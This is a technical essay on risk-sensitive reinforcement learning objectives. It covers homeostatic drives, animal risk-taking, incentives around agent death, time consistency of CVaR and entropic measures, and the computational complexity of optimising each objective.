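The best-known biological theory of risk-taking makes a similar prediction. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996), in *Risky Theories*, describe a 1981 model by Stephens in which a small bird needs enough reserves at nightfall to survive until morning. If a constant food source would provide enough, the bird should choose it. If not, its only chance of surviving is a variable source that might supply more than average. Under this energy budget rule, animals avoid risk when they expect to have enough food and gamble when they don't.

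The model maximises the chance that a total exceeds a threshold. But the bird doesn't have to remember what it has eaten, because its body stores the food and its reserves already record the total. If the reserve at dusk has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the bird needs R to survive, then

$$P(\text{survival}) = 1 - \Phi\Big(\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Raising σ brings the fraction closer to zero. This hurts a bird whose average is above R and helps one whose average is below it. With R = 1 and σ = 0.33 for the variable source, the chances are:

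| Average reserve at dusk | Constant source | Variable source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 38% |
| 1.1 | 100% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 94% |
| 2.3 | 100% | Over 99.9% |

The rule conflicts with Keramati and Gutkin's convex drive, which makes a hungry agent avoid any gamble that stays below its set point, however badly the agent is doing. An experiment that moved animals across the survival threshold could therefore distinguish between the two theories.

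One such experiment supports the rule. Caraco and colleagues offered yellow-eyed juncos a choice between four seeds on every visit and an even chance of one or seven. The birds preferred the variable option at 1°C, when they needed more energy, and the constant one at 19°C. Earlier experiments with juncos had controlled the birds' energy budgets by making them wait longer after a larger meal, so the delay varied as well as the amount. Kacelnik and Bateson point out that changing the temperature instead avoids this problem.

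The wider evidence is less favourable. Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies and found that animals usually avoid variable amounts of food and are sometimes indifferent, and that the energy budget affected the choice in only some studies. When the delay before food varies, animals consistently prefer the variable option. Kacelnik and Bateson explain this pattern by Weber's law, the principle that animals perceive differences in proportion to the size of what they compare. Their explanation attributes risk preferences to how animals process information, but it doesn't explain why the energy budget ever matters.

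*On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity* (Lim, Wittek and Parkinson, 2015) reports that a 2013 review by Kacelnik and El Mouden also judged the support for the rule to be weak. The paper still defends a gradual version of the rule. In the table, choosing the wrong source lowers a bird's chance of survival by 38 percentage points close to the threshold and by almost nothing far from it. Natural selection would therefore have little effect on the choices of well-fed animals, or of animals that will almost certainly starve either way. This could explain why studies that fail to support the rule tend to use larger species, which can survive a night without much food.

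The gradual version fits more of the data, partly because it rules out less. When selection is weak, it allows an animal to avoid risk, seek it or be indifferent. Testing it requires knowing how close each animal is to starvation, which few laboratory treatments establish. Leblond and colleagues found that mice became more averse to risk after going without food or water, and they note that this contradicts the rule if deprivation counts as a negative energy budget. But a hungry mouse may still expect enough food to survive whichever lever it presses.

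In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (2025), rats spent less time in risky food patches than in standard ones when travel between patches was quick. When travel was slow, which made food scarcer, they spent equal time in both. The rats were therefore more tolerant of risk when food was scarcer, as the rule suggests, but they did not prefer it.

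Stephens's model also checks the bird's reserves only at dusk. If the bird could starve at noon, a gamble that improved its chances of a sufficient total could kill it before dusk.

### When death ends the costs

A per-step penalty can make dying the better option for an agent. Suppose an agent receives a penalty of 1 at every step and γ is 0.9. If it lives forever, its total discounted penalty is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If death ends the per-step penalties, the agent prefers to die at once unless the penalty for dying is more than 10. At γ = 0.99, this threshold is 100. An agent that will return to its set point after five steps faces a total of only about 4.1 at γ = 0.9, so a smaller penalty for dying would keep it alive. A penalty for dying that is large enough for agents that recover quickly can therefore be too small for one that doesn't.

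Positive rewards have the opposite effect. In a grid world that Geibel and Wysotzki tested, the agent received 1 for reaching a goal and no explicit penalty for entering a fatal square. It still had a reason to avoid those squares, because dying would prevent it from reaching a goal. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best if a run never ends, but it can when the agent can die, because the constant can determine whether staying alive gives a higher return than dying.

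Drive-reduction reward changes the incentive but does not remove it. An agent that stays at a fixed deviation has a constant drive, so its reward is 0 at every step. If rewards stop at death, a dead agent also gets 0, so dying at a deviation gives the same return as staying there forever. A hungry agent that can still recover does better by living, because recovery brings a positive reward.

But the same agent loses no return by dying at its set point. Suppose its drive is 0 now and will be 1 at every later step. Living brings a return of −1, and dying brings 0. More generally, under drive reduction, dying is better whenever the present drive is lower than the discounted average of the future ones. Under a plain per-step penalty, the agent instead has a reason to die when its future looks bad enough. The two objectives are therefore not equivalent if death simply stops the rewards.

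A limit on the probability of failure doesn't solve this problem. If an agent is allowed to die in up to 10% of runs, and dying ends its penalties, it has an incentive to die deliberately in the full 10%.

The designer can restore the equivalence by treating death as a permanent internal state with its own drive, D_dead. The per-step agent then incurs a penalty of D_dead/(1 − γ) for dying, and the drive-reduction agent loses the difference between D_dead and its present drive. At γ = 0.9, the break-even penalty of 10 corresponds to a D_dead of 1, the same drive the agent would have if it stayed alive. To keep the agent from choosing death, the designer has to set D_dead above the drive in any living state where the agent might get stuck.

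## Does the agent keep to the plan it made at the start?

The robot with a collision limit had to update its allowance during the run, because from some states it could not meet the original 10%. Risk measures on the total return raise a similar problem. A criterion is time-consistent if the plan that scores best at the start still scores best when the agent reaches the later steps. CVaR at a fixed level is not time-consistent.

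Suppose a fair coin flip either gives the agent 20 and ends the run, or leads to a choice between a sure 4 and a second flip that gives either 0 or 10. The agent maximises CVaR at 50%.

| | Take the sure 4 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Possible totals at the start | 20 (50%), 4 (50%) | 20 (50%), 10 (25%), 0 (25%) |
| CVaR at the start | 4 | 5 |
| CVaR at the choice | 4 | 0 |

At the start, the worst half of the runs are those in which the agent loses the first flip. CVaR at 50% is therefore the average return after a loss, which is 5 if the agent then gambles and 4 if it takes the sure amount, so it plans to gamble. Once it has lost the flip, the worst half of the remaining outcomes is the case in which the gamble yields nothing, so it prefers the sure 4. It abandons its plan even though it knew from the start that it might lose the flip.

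### Which objectives can reverse

Preferences based on an expected sum of fixed per-step penalties can't reverse like this. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) writes the expected return as a sum of the values of the possible first states, each weighted by its probability. The same can be done at any later step. The agent's choice in a state changes only that state's term, and multiplying the term by a probability and a discount factor doesn't change which option is better.

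For example, suppose the penalty is the squared distance of the total from a set point of 10. At the choice, the expected penalty is 36 for the sure 4 and 50 for the gamble. At the start, both figures are halved and the winning side of the first flip adds 50 to each, giving 68 and 75. The sure 4 is better both times. The argument requires the set point to stay fixed and each step's discount relative to the next to stay the same.

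An agent penalized for variance around its own mean can abandon its plan. With w = 0.05, a mean-variance agent at the start scores the gamble at 9.06 and the sure 4 at 8.80, so it plans to gamble. When it reaches the choice, it scores them at 3.75 and 4, so it takes the sure 4. As in Sobel's formula, part of the variance at the start comes from the first flip and part from what follows. Gambling adds 12.5 to the variance from what follows. But it also raises the average after a loss from 4 to 5, closer to the 20 from a win, which lowers the variance from the first flip from 64 to 56.25. After the first flip, only the added variance still counts. An agent penalized for reward volatility can change its plan for the same reason, since the target in that penalty also moves with the agent's average.

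### Committing to the first plan

The agent can carry out its original plan, which finance researchers call precommitment. It then gets the best CVaR as measured at the start, but after losing the first flip it has to gamble, even though it would choose the sure 4 if it applied its criterion again at that point.

Equivalently, the agent's CVaR level changes during the run. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) credits Godin with showing in 2016 that a committed CVaR plan is time-consistent in this sense, under technical conditions, and adds that the changing levels are hard to derive. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, calculate these levels from the return distribution their learning algorithm estimates. Apart from a correction for distributions with jumps, the new level is the probability, given what has happened so far, that the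 total return will be at or below the original value-at-risk.

In the coin-flip example, that threshold is 10. After a loss, the total cannot exceed 10, so the level rises to 100% and the agent maximises the plain average. After a win, the level falls to 0. The two levels average 50%, as the robot's collision allowance also kept its average. In an example from Moghimi and Ku, a level of 40% becomes 50% in a state the agent reaches 60% of the time, and 25% in the other state.

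However, knowing the current level is not enough to find the best plan. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) describes a problem in which starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all lead to a level of 50% in the same state, but each requires a different action there. Moghimi and Ku use the levels only to explain a policy they found by other means.

### Planning again at each step

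An agent can also reapply the same CVaR level at every step. Suppose someone offers it a sure 4.5 before the first flip. It declines because its plan to gamble scores 5. But if it loses the flip, it will take the 4, so its possible totals are 20 and 4, which score 4. An agent that predicted its own change of mind would accept the 4.5.

Moghimi and Ku tested an agent that applies CVaR at each step in a simulated trading task. At a level of 50%, its CVaR was 0.14, against 0.27 and 0.28 for two agents that optimised the CVaR of the whole return. At 20%, its CVaR was slightly better than theirs, at −0.17 against −0.21 and −0.27, but its average return was lower, at 0.40 against 0.56 and 0.64. In a harder landing task, the results varied too much between training runs to tell the methods apart. So reapplying a fixed level at each step doesn't always lower the CVaR that an agent achieves.

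### Nested risk measures

The third response is to change the criterion. A nested risk measure starts at the end of the run and applies a one-step risk measure ρ to the value of what follows:

$$v(s) = \max_a\, \rho\big(r + v(s')\big)$$

This is the Bellman equation without discounting, with ρ in place of the average over next states. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) sets out the theory behind it, which Ruszczyński developed in 2010. He proved that a time-consistent measure must have this nested form if it meets three conditions: a run of zero costs has zero risk, higher costs never lower the risk, and a known present cost adds to the risk of what follows. *Composition of Time-Consistent Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures in Discrete Time* (Cheridito and Kupper, 2010) also shows that every time-consistent measure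 of the type it studies is a composition of one-step measures.

A risk measure is Markov if the risk it assigns to the future depends on the past only through the current state, so the agent needs no record of its history. Fan and Ruszczyński concede in *Process-Based Risk Measures and Risk-Averse Control of Discrete-Time Systems* (2014) that the original construction of these measures "appeared somewhat arbitrary", and they derive the measures' structure from a new consistency condition instead.

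With nested CVaR at 50%, the second coin flip is worth 0, so the agent plans to take the sure 4 instead. The first flip then yields 20 or 4, so it is worth 4. The agent makes the same choice at the start and after a loss.

The drawback is that the score no longer depends only on the distribution of the total. The plan to gamble has a nested value of 0, although its total has a CVaR of 5. If a single draw decided between 20, 10 and 0 with the same probabilities, the nested value would also be 5. The agent's preferences therefore depend on how the uncertainty resolves, like those of agents with recursive preferences in economics, who may pay to learn an outcome early.

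The gap can become large over many steps. The forager that got either 0 or 10 units of food each day, decided by a new coin flip, had a CVaR at 50% of 37.7 over ten days. Its nested CVaR is 0, the total it would get if it lost all ten flips, which happens about once in a thousand runs. If it maximized nested CVaR, it would give up the feeding ground for a guaranteed total of 1 unit.

A milder one-step measure reduces this problem. Ruszczyński and Zhang propose drawing a small number of possible next states, taking the worst value among them, and averaging that value over all such draws. With two draws, each of the forager's flips is worth 2.5 and the ten days are worth 25, half the average. This total still combines ten separate one-step values, so a designer can't tell from it how often the forager will end up with little food.

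Under nested CVaR, an agent can also start with an optimal plan that it later prefers to change. Suppose the first flip gives 0 instead of 20 when it ends the run. The nested value at the start is then 0 whatever the agent plans to do if the run continues, so a plan to gamble at that point counts as optimal, even though the agent strictly prefers the sure 4 when it gets there. The agent can avoid this by working backwards and choosing the best action in every state, or by giving some weight to the ordinary average in each one-step measure, which breaks such ties.

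### Why the entropic value is special

The entropic value avoids reversals and still depends on the whole distribution of the total. With β = 0.1, the sure 4 has a higher value than the gamble both at the start (9.09 against 8.92) and at the choice (4 against 3.80). The ranking holds because exp(−β(a + b)) equals exp(−βa) × exp(−βb), where a is the reward already collected and b is the reward still to come. At the choice, the first factor is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and the second is averaged in the ordinary way over what may happen next.

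Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove that no other risk measure does this, under the following conditions (written here for returns):

- The score at the start depends only on the distribution of the total. This is called law invariance.
- Replacing everything after some step with its certainty equivalent at that step leaves the starting score unchanged. This is their form of time consistency.
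- A known extra amount raises the score by that amount, zero scores zero, and a better outcome never lowers the score.
- Any possible loss, however small or unlikely, makes a total that is otherwise zero score below zero.
- Every step brings a fresh random draw that is rich enough to produce any bounded distribution.

The score must then be the entropic value with the same β throughout the run, or one of its limits (the expected return or the worst possible total). Negative values of β, which make the agent risk-seeking, also satisfy the conditions.

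The proof starts with a tiny coin flip between +ε and −ε, and the compensation that would make the agent indifferent to taking it. Under the conditions, this compensation is the same at every step, whatever has happened so far. The agent is therefore indifferent to a long series of compensated flips, whatever rule is used to stop the series. By choosing when to stop, we can approximate any bounded distribution of totals, so the agent's attitude to tiny flips determines its attitude to all such gambles.

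This also shows why CVaR fails. To accept a fair coin flip that wins or loses ε, an agent that maximises CVaR at 80% needs compensation in proportion to the stake, ε/4, however small ε is. An entropic agent needs only about βε²/2 when ε is small. To match the CVaR agent on ever smaller flips, β would have to grow without limit, and in that limit the entropic agent considers only the worst case.

The original theorem concerns runs without a fixed end, but Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre prove in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) that two steps are enough. *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures* (2026) gives a counterpart in continuous time. Within a family of criteria based on loss functions, only those with a linear or exponential loss function can be time-consistent.

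Beiglböck and colleagues consider law invariance too strong for sequential problems because it prevents the score from depending on when the agent learns its outcome. If the score may also depend on that timing, other criteria meet the relaxed conditions, including nested CVaR and any other nested measure whose one-step measures depend only on distributions.

Kupper and Schachermayer also show that if the rule about known extra amounts is dropped, the certainty equivalent of any continuous, increasing utility function is time-consistent. But the agent must keep applying the function to its total since the start. An agent with a square-root utility takes the sure 4 if it has collected nothing, and gambles if it has collected 100. It can foresee both choices, and it departs from its plan only if it resets its total to zero along the way.

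An entropic agent whose β changes during the run is no longer fully consistent, but it can remain partly consistent. According to *Dynamic risk measures* (2010), the agent rejects today whatever it is sure to reject tomorrow if β never rises, and accepts today whatever it is sure to accept tomorrow if β never falls. Discounting causes a related problem because it shrinks later rewards while β stays the same.

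### Is a reversal a mistake?

An agent that reverses its plan does worse by its own standard, as when it refused the sure 4.5. The case for reversing anyway is that after losing the first flip, the agent can no longer get the 20, and it is odd for a prize it has missed to affect what it does next. That prize does affect an agent that commits to its plan. If the prize had been 3 instead of 20, the agent would face the same choice after losing the flip, but it would have committed to the sure 4, because that plan would have a CVaR of 3 and the plan to gamble a CVaR of 1.5.

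Which argument is stronger depends on who the score is for. If a company has thousands of robots facing these flips and judges them by the worst half of the fleet, it should want the losers of the first flip to gamble, since gambling gives them 5 on average instead of 4. For a single animal that has to live on what it gets from here, the runs in which it won the first flip are irrelevant. Stormwater rules resemble the company's case because engineers set them in advance for the whole range of storms. A pump that replanned during a bad storm could miss the standard it was tuned to meet.

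Rojas and Lee (2025) go further in *Ergodic Risk Measures* and argue that strict time consistency is incompatible with lifelong learning. They say an agent with a nested measure can't let new observations change how risky one option looks relative to another. This seems too strong. Time consistency requires that if one option will look better than another tomorrow whatever the agent observes, it also looks better today. The ranking can still depend on what the agent observes. For example, an agent that maximises expected return is time-consistent, and it can still learn that a feeding ground is poor and leave.

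Their argument is stronger when the agent's attitude to risk changes, or when the world changes in a way the agent's model assigned no probability to. For these situations they propose ergodic risk measures, which an agent can calculate from a limited stretch of recent experience but which don't strictly enforce time consistency. Their main example is the long-run average of a risk measure applied to individual rewards.

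In one test, an agent chose between a steady state with rewards around −0.7 and a variable one with rewards around −1.0 or −0.2. When Rojas and Lee lowered its CVaR level from 90% to 10% halfway through, it moved from the variable state to the steady one. In another test, they changed the reward distributions twice, and the agent found the state with the better CVaR each time. The tests show that the method adapts, but none includes an agent that uses a nested measure and keeps learning. Like a penalty on single rewards, the score does not depend on whether bad steps come in long streaks.

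Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, start with a policy and construct risk measures that make it time-consistent. They can do this because a policy's time consistency depends on the risk measures used to evaluate its later steps. The construction works for any policy that no other policy is certain to beat. It compares the policy with each alternative only in cases where the policy does at least as well.

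In the coin-flip example, this would justify gambling by counting only the case where the second coin gives 10, which makes the sure 4 worse by 6. It would equally justify taking the sure 4 by counting only the case where the coin gives 0. Shapiro and Li note that their measures depend on the chosen policy and are not law invariant. Consistency of this kind is therefore a reason to prefer one policy to another only if the designer chose the later measures before the policy.

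## How hard is each objective to optimise?

A per-step penalty is the easy case. Once the state includes the agent's internal state, the penalty works as an ordinary reward, so any standard planning or learning algorithm can optimise it. If the run never ends and the agent discounts future rewards, some optimal policy is stationary, meaning it takes the same action in the same state regardless of the time step or what happened before.

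Including internal variables in the state multiplies the number of possible states. Suppose a robot can be in 100 places and the designer divides each internal variable into 20 levels. With battery charge alone there are 2,000 states, and with charge, temperature, motor wear and lubricant there are 16 million. Neural networks don't have to list these states one by one, but the agent still needs to experience enough combinations to learn what to do in them.

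The agent also has to observe its internal state. If the battery gauge is noisy, earlier readings can contain relevant information that the latest one lacks, so the best action can depend on the whole history of readings. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) avoids policies based on the full history because learning them can be intractable. The total reward so far is easier to track, since the agent can usually add up the rewards it receives.

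### Exponential utility

Return criteria are harder in general, but the entropic value is nearly as easy as the plain average. Let W(s) be the lowest expected value of exp(−β × remaining reward) that the agent can reach from state s. Without discounting,

$$W(s) = \min_a \Big[ e^{-\beta r(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, W(s') \Big]$$

and the entropic value is −(1/β) log W(s). This is the Bellman equation with a product in place of the sum. (If the reward is random, its exponential goes inside the average.)

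For example, in a two-day game, a coin flip gives the agent 0 or 5 on the first day. On the second day, the agent can take a sure 4 or gamble on an even chance of 0 or 10. With β = 0.1, exp(−β × reward) is 0.670 for the sure 4 and averages 0.684 for the gamble. Lower is better, so the agent takes the sure 4. Multiplying 0.670 by the first day's average of exp(0) and exp(−0.5), which is 0.803, gives 0.538 and an entropic value of 6.2. The first day's reward scales both options by the same factor, so, as in the last section, the agent doesn't need to remember it.

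Discounting complicates this. From the next step on, every reward counts γ times as much, which has the same effect on the exponential as multiplying β by γ. The equation becomes

$$W(s,\beta) = \min_a \Big[ e^{-\beta r(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, W(s',\gamma\beta) \Big]$$

Suppose an agent with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 chooses between the sure 4 and the gamble every day. Its β falls to 0.09 on the second day and 0.081 on the third. The gamble is worth more than 4 once β is below about 0.082, so the agent takes the sure 4 twice and gambles from the third day on. The best policy is therefore not stationary, but the agent only has to keep track of the date.

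In *Risk-Sensitive Dividend Problems* (2013), Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz name Jaquette, and Chung and Sobel (1987), among the first to study discounted rewards under exponential utility. They study an insurance company that pays dividends until it is ruined. If the company is risk-neutral, the best policy divides the possible surpluses into fixed bands, which determine when to pay and how much. Under exponential utility, the best policy still has bands, but they change over time. Under a power utility, the decision also depends on past dividends, and they could identify only part of the policy's structure.

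### The limits of exact dynamic programming

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that almost no other criterion has a Bellman equation like this. They consider runs with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, and criteria that vary continuously with the return distribution. Of these criteria, dynamic programming can exactly optimise only the expected return, the entropic value, and those that rank distributions in the same way as one of these. Distributional reinforcement learning, which stores the whole distribution of the remaining reward for every state, can't exactly optimise any others.

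The proof starts from two properties that the criterion must have:

- **Independence.** If the agent prefers one distribution to another, mixing both with the same third distribution must not reverse the preference. Dynamic programming needs this because it chooses the action in each next state without considering the other states the agent might have reached. CVaR fails here. In the last section's example, the sure 4 beat the gamble on its own but lost to it once both came with a 50% chance of 20.
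- **Translation.** Adding the same known amount to both distributions must not reverse the preference either, because the algorithm chooses later actions without knowing what the agent has already collected. The last section's square-root utility fails, since the agent's choice depended on how much it had already collected.

A classic theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern says that a continuous criterion with the independence property ranks distributions by the expected value of some utility function u. The translation property then requires u(x + c) to rank gambles exactly as u(x) does. Two utility functions rank gambles alike only if one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, so

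$$u(x+c) = a(c)\,u(x) + b(c)$$

with a(c) positive. The only continuous, increasing functions that satisfy this for every c are straight lines and exponentials.

With discounting, even the exponential drops off the list, because β has to change at every step. (Marthe and colleagues mention this repair but print the factor at step h as γ^(−h), which would make β grow. It should be γ^h.)

Evaluating a given policy is easier than finding the best one. Sobel's formula computes the variance of a policy's return one step at a time, though no such formula finds the policy with the best mean-variance score. For CVaR, an algorithm can approximate the return distribution by N equally likely values. Marthe and colleagues show that the error in the CVaR is then at most

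$$\frac{H^2 \Delta}{2N\alpha}$$

for a run of H steps whose single rewards span a range Δ. Doubling the length of the run therefore takes four times as many values to keep the same bound. In a test with 70 coin-flip rewards and 1,000 values, the error did grow with the square of the number of steps, although the bound was too high by a constant factor.

### Adding the total so far to the state

The theorem limits algorithms that work with the original state. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that for CVaR, adding one number to the state is enough. Moghimi and Ku explain the argument using Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR as a maximum over a trial threshold. The designer maximises over both the policy and the threshold, and can do so in either order. For a fixed threshold, the agent only has to minimise the expected amount by which its return falls below that threshold, which is an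 ordinary expected sum if the state includes the total so far.

Suppose the agent in the two-day game maximises CVaR at 75%, and the trial threshold is 9. On the second day its options are:

| Original state | Reward so far | Shortfall with the sure 4 | Average shortfall with the gamble | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second day | 0 | 5 | 4.5 | Gamble |
| Second day | 5 | 0 | 2 | Sure 4 |

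The two rows have the same original state but different best actions. The average shortfall is 2.25, so the score at this threshold is 9 − 2.25/0.75 = 6. With a threshold of 6, the agent instead always takes the sure 4 and scores 4.7, and with a threshold of 15 it always gambles and scores 5. No threshold gives a score above 6, so 6 is the best possible CVaR. An agent that couldn't remember its first reward would do best by always taking the sure 4, for a CVaR of 5.7.

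The difficulty is the number of possible totals. Ten coin flips for the same stake have only 11 possible totals, but with ten different stakes there can be 1,024, and each further flip can double the number. In practice an algorithm has to round the totals or learn a function that covers all of them.

The same idea works for other utility functions, though with discounting the agent generally has to track the current discount factor as well. Moghimi and Ku extend it to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaR at several levels. Optimising these means searching over a family of concave functions instead of a single threshold. Their algorithm alternates between updating the function and updating the policy. They prove that the score never falls from one round to the next, but this doesn't guarantee that the algorithm reaches the best policy.

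### Distributional dynamic programming with a stock

Ávila Pires and colleagues combine the two ideas. Their algorithm stores the distribution of the remaining return and also adds a record of past rewards to the state. They call this record a stock:

$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_t}{\gamma}$$

Dividing by γ keeps the stock on the same scale as the return from the current step onward. The designer chooses the stock's starting value. With a threshold of 9 and no discounting, the stock starts at −9 and reaches 0 when the agent has collected a total reward of 9.

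In runs of fixed length without discounting, the method finds the best policy for any expected utility. It can also handle some criteria that aren't expected utilities, such as one that accepts only policies certain to end at zero or above. With discounting, the criterion must rank distributions the same way after every total is multiplied by γ. The expected shortfall below zero meets this condition but exponential utility doesn't, so the stock can't replace the date in the earlier equation. For runs that never end, the proof also needs a limit on the slope of the utility function, which rules out the squared distance. Whether the method fails without that limit is partly open, because the paper has a counterexample for a utility that jumps but none for the square.

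The paper lists homeostatic regulation among its applications, with the stock as the deviation from the set point. But its objective penalises only the deviation that remains after the total return is added, while the battery agent's objective also penalises every deviation along the way.

The researchers tested the approach with a neural-network agent. In a small grid, the agent had to produce a requested total by visiting a cell worth 2 and a cell worth −1. It averaged 6.95 when asked for 7 and −7.87 when asked for −8. In another grid, a safe exit gave a reward of 1, and an exit with a larger reward lay behind cells that gave −2 half of the time. The same trained agent took the safe exit at low CVaR levels and moved to the risky one as the level rose. Sometimes it collected nothing, which is a poor result at any level. The researchers trace this to errors in choosing the starting stock,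 which could make every action look equally good.

The video game Pong was harder. The agent averaged 1.90 when the target discounted score was 2 and −3.97 when it was −4, but only 2.26 when it was 4. The researchers had to shorten the games from thirty minutes to 25 seconds, because after 25 seconds a point counted for only about a third of its initial value. They also replaced the stock values in recorded games with random ones so that the agent could learn from the same play at many different stocks, and they couldn't reproduce the results without this step.

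That trick works because the stock doesn't affect how the ball and paddles move in Pong. A designer can't just rewrite the battery level in a robot's recorded experience, because a robot with a flat battery would have stopped moving. So an agent can need more experience to learn about an internal state than about a record of past rewards, even though the objective based on the internal state is simpler.

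This agent estimates the distribution of each total separately. This is a further problem when a drive combines several needs, because a drive such as a Euclidean distance depends on how the totals vary together.

### Why tracking the risk level fails

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm that adds the current CVaR level to the state instead of the running total. The level is appealing because it always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a running total can take any value. Many others built on this algorithm until Hau and colleagues published counterexamples in 2023.

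If we lower the prize for winning the first flip from 20 to 6, the last section's coin-flip example shows what goes wrong. After a loss, the agent still chooses between the sure 4 and the gamble. At the 50% level, planning to take the sure 4 has a CVaR of 4 and planning to gamble has a CVaR of 3, so the best possible CVaR is 4.

The algorithm instead considers every pair of levels for the two branches that averages 50%. For each pair, it finds the agent's best action at the assigned level and weights each branch's CVaR by that branch's level. It then takes the lowest score.

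| Level after a loss | Level after a win | Best action after a loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Sure 4 | 5 |
| 83% | 17% | Either | 4.33 |
| 100% | 0% | Gamble | 5 |

The lowest score is 4.33, which no policy can achieve, because the calculation lets the agent switch actions as the level changes. A real agent takes one action after a loss, and the levels that give the lowest score depend on that action. The lowest score is 4 for the sure 4, at levels of 100% and 0%, and 3 for the gamble, at 50% and 50%. An agent that followed the table could also break the tie at 83% in favour of the gamble and choose the worse plan.

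*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* proves that this kind of calculation never understates a policy's CVaR and is exact unless the policy reacts to the level. A better algorithm wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the current level isn't always enough to determine the best action (see the previous section).

The paper therefore recommends training a separate policy for each starting level. The experiments with a stock suggest this isn't always necessary. In them, one trained agent covered many levels because different starting levels gave it different starting stocks.

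### The variance of the return

To optimise mean-variance, the agent must also know its total return so far, and the problem is hard even with that record. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) proved in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that finding the policy with the highest mean under a limit on the variance is NP-hard. It is therefore at least as hard as a large class of problems that no known algorithm can solve in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

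A small example shows why the variance of the total return can be hard to minimise. Suppose a coin flip either gives the agent 18 and ends the run, or offers it four items worth 4, 7, 9 and 14, each of which it can take or leave. The variance is zero only if the agent takes items worth exactly 18, in this case 4 and 14. With 50 items there are more than 10¹⁵ possible selections, and deciding whether any of them adds up to a given total is NP-hard. The problem becomes manageable if the values are small whole numbers. Fifty items worth at most 100 each have at most 5,001 possible totals, which dynamic programming can work through.

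Xia and Yu's algorithm alternates between setting a target for the total return and finding the best policy for that target. They show that the possible targets divide into finitely many intervals, with a single policy that is best throughout each one. Within an interval, the score is a downward-curving parabola in the target, but the whole curve can have several peaks, so the algorithm may stop at a local optimum.

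The algorithm reaches the global optimum if states and actions vary continuously over convex ranges and the next state and reward are linear in both. The item puzzle doesn't meet these conditions because the agent must take an item whole or leave it. An investor can put any amount into an asset, and in Xia and Yu's portfolio example, starting targets of 2, 5, 10, 12 and 20 all led to the same best target of 10.1. The investor also doesn't need a separate record of past rewards, since current wealth already includes them.

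The table compares these objectives with two from earlier sections, reward volatility and nested risk measures, which need no record of past rewards.

| Objective | Extra state needed | What the best policy depends on | Known complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step penalty | Internal state | State only, if the run never ends | Polynomial in the number of states |
| Reward volatility | None | State only, if the run never ends | A series of ordinary problems, which may stop at a local optimum |
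| Entropic value, fixed length, no discounting | None | State and steps left | About the same as for expected return |
| Entropic value with discounting | Date | State and date | One backward step per date |
| Nested risk measure, fixed length | None | State and steps left | One backward pass, with a risk calculation at each state |
| CVaR | Total so far, relative to a threshold | State and total so far | An ordinary problem with more states, plus a search for the threshold |
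| Other expected utilities | Total so far, and usually the date if there is discounting | State and this record | An ordinary problem with more states |
| Mean-variance of the return | Total so far, relative to a target | State and total so far | NP-hard; the alternating algorithm guarantees a local optimum |

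## When do the two kinds of objective coincide?

Per-step penalties are the easiest of these objectives to optimise, but Skalse and Abate prove that a designer can't make an agent cautious about its total return by choosing a new reward for each step, if that reward depends on the same states and actions as the old one. If two reward functions rank every possible run in the same order and γ is at least 0.5, the return under one is a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant. No such reward can therefore express an exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utility of the return, because these utilities are not linear.

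### Why a new reward can't bend the return

Suppose an agent can earn 0, 4 or 10 at every step, and γ is 0.9. Always earning 4 gives a return of 40. A run that switches between 0 and 10 also gives exactly 40 if the discount weights of the steps that earn 10 add up to 4. A new reward r′ that keeps the old ranking has to score these two runs equally, and all the weights add up to 10, so

$$10\,r'(4) = 6\,r'(0) + 4\,r'(10)$$

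The new reward for 4 therefore lies 40% of the way from the new reward for 0 to the new reward for 10, just as 4 lies 40% of the way from 0 to 10.

The condition on γ guarantees that the mixed run exists. If γ is at least 0.5, sums of different powers of γ can reach every number from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), but if γ is smaller there are gaps. Skalse and Abate leave open whether their theorem needs this condition, but it does need some lower limit on γ. For example, if γ = 0.1 and the possible rewards are 0, 5 and 10, the first step on which two runs differ outweighs all later steps combined. The same is true for rewards of 0, 3 and 10, so both sets rank all runs identically, although neither return is a straight-line function of the other.

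A simpler argument works for risk-averse utilities at any γ above 0. The offsetting and all-or-nothing plans have the same expected sum of per-step rewards, but the offsetting plan has a higher expected utility when utility is a strictly concave function of the total.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a more general result by Bowling and colleagues. A per-step reward can represent a preference over policies if and only if that preference satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, which include independence, and a fifth called temporal γ-indifference. Without discounting, the fifth axiom in effect makes the agent indifferent to whether good periods occur together. CVaR fails independence, while exponential utility fails only temporal γ-indifference.

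### Trees and single policies

Skalse and Abate's theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including sequences that can't happen in a particular environment. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state. The state then determines the total so far, so the designer can give a reward at the end of the run that is any function of that total. With a square-root utility, a run that ends with a total of 4 would receive a reward of 2.

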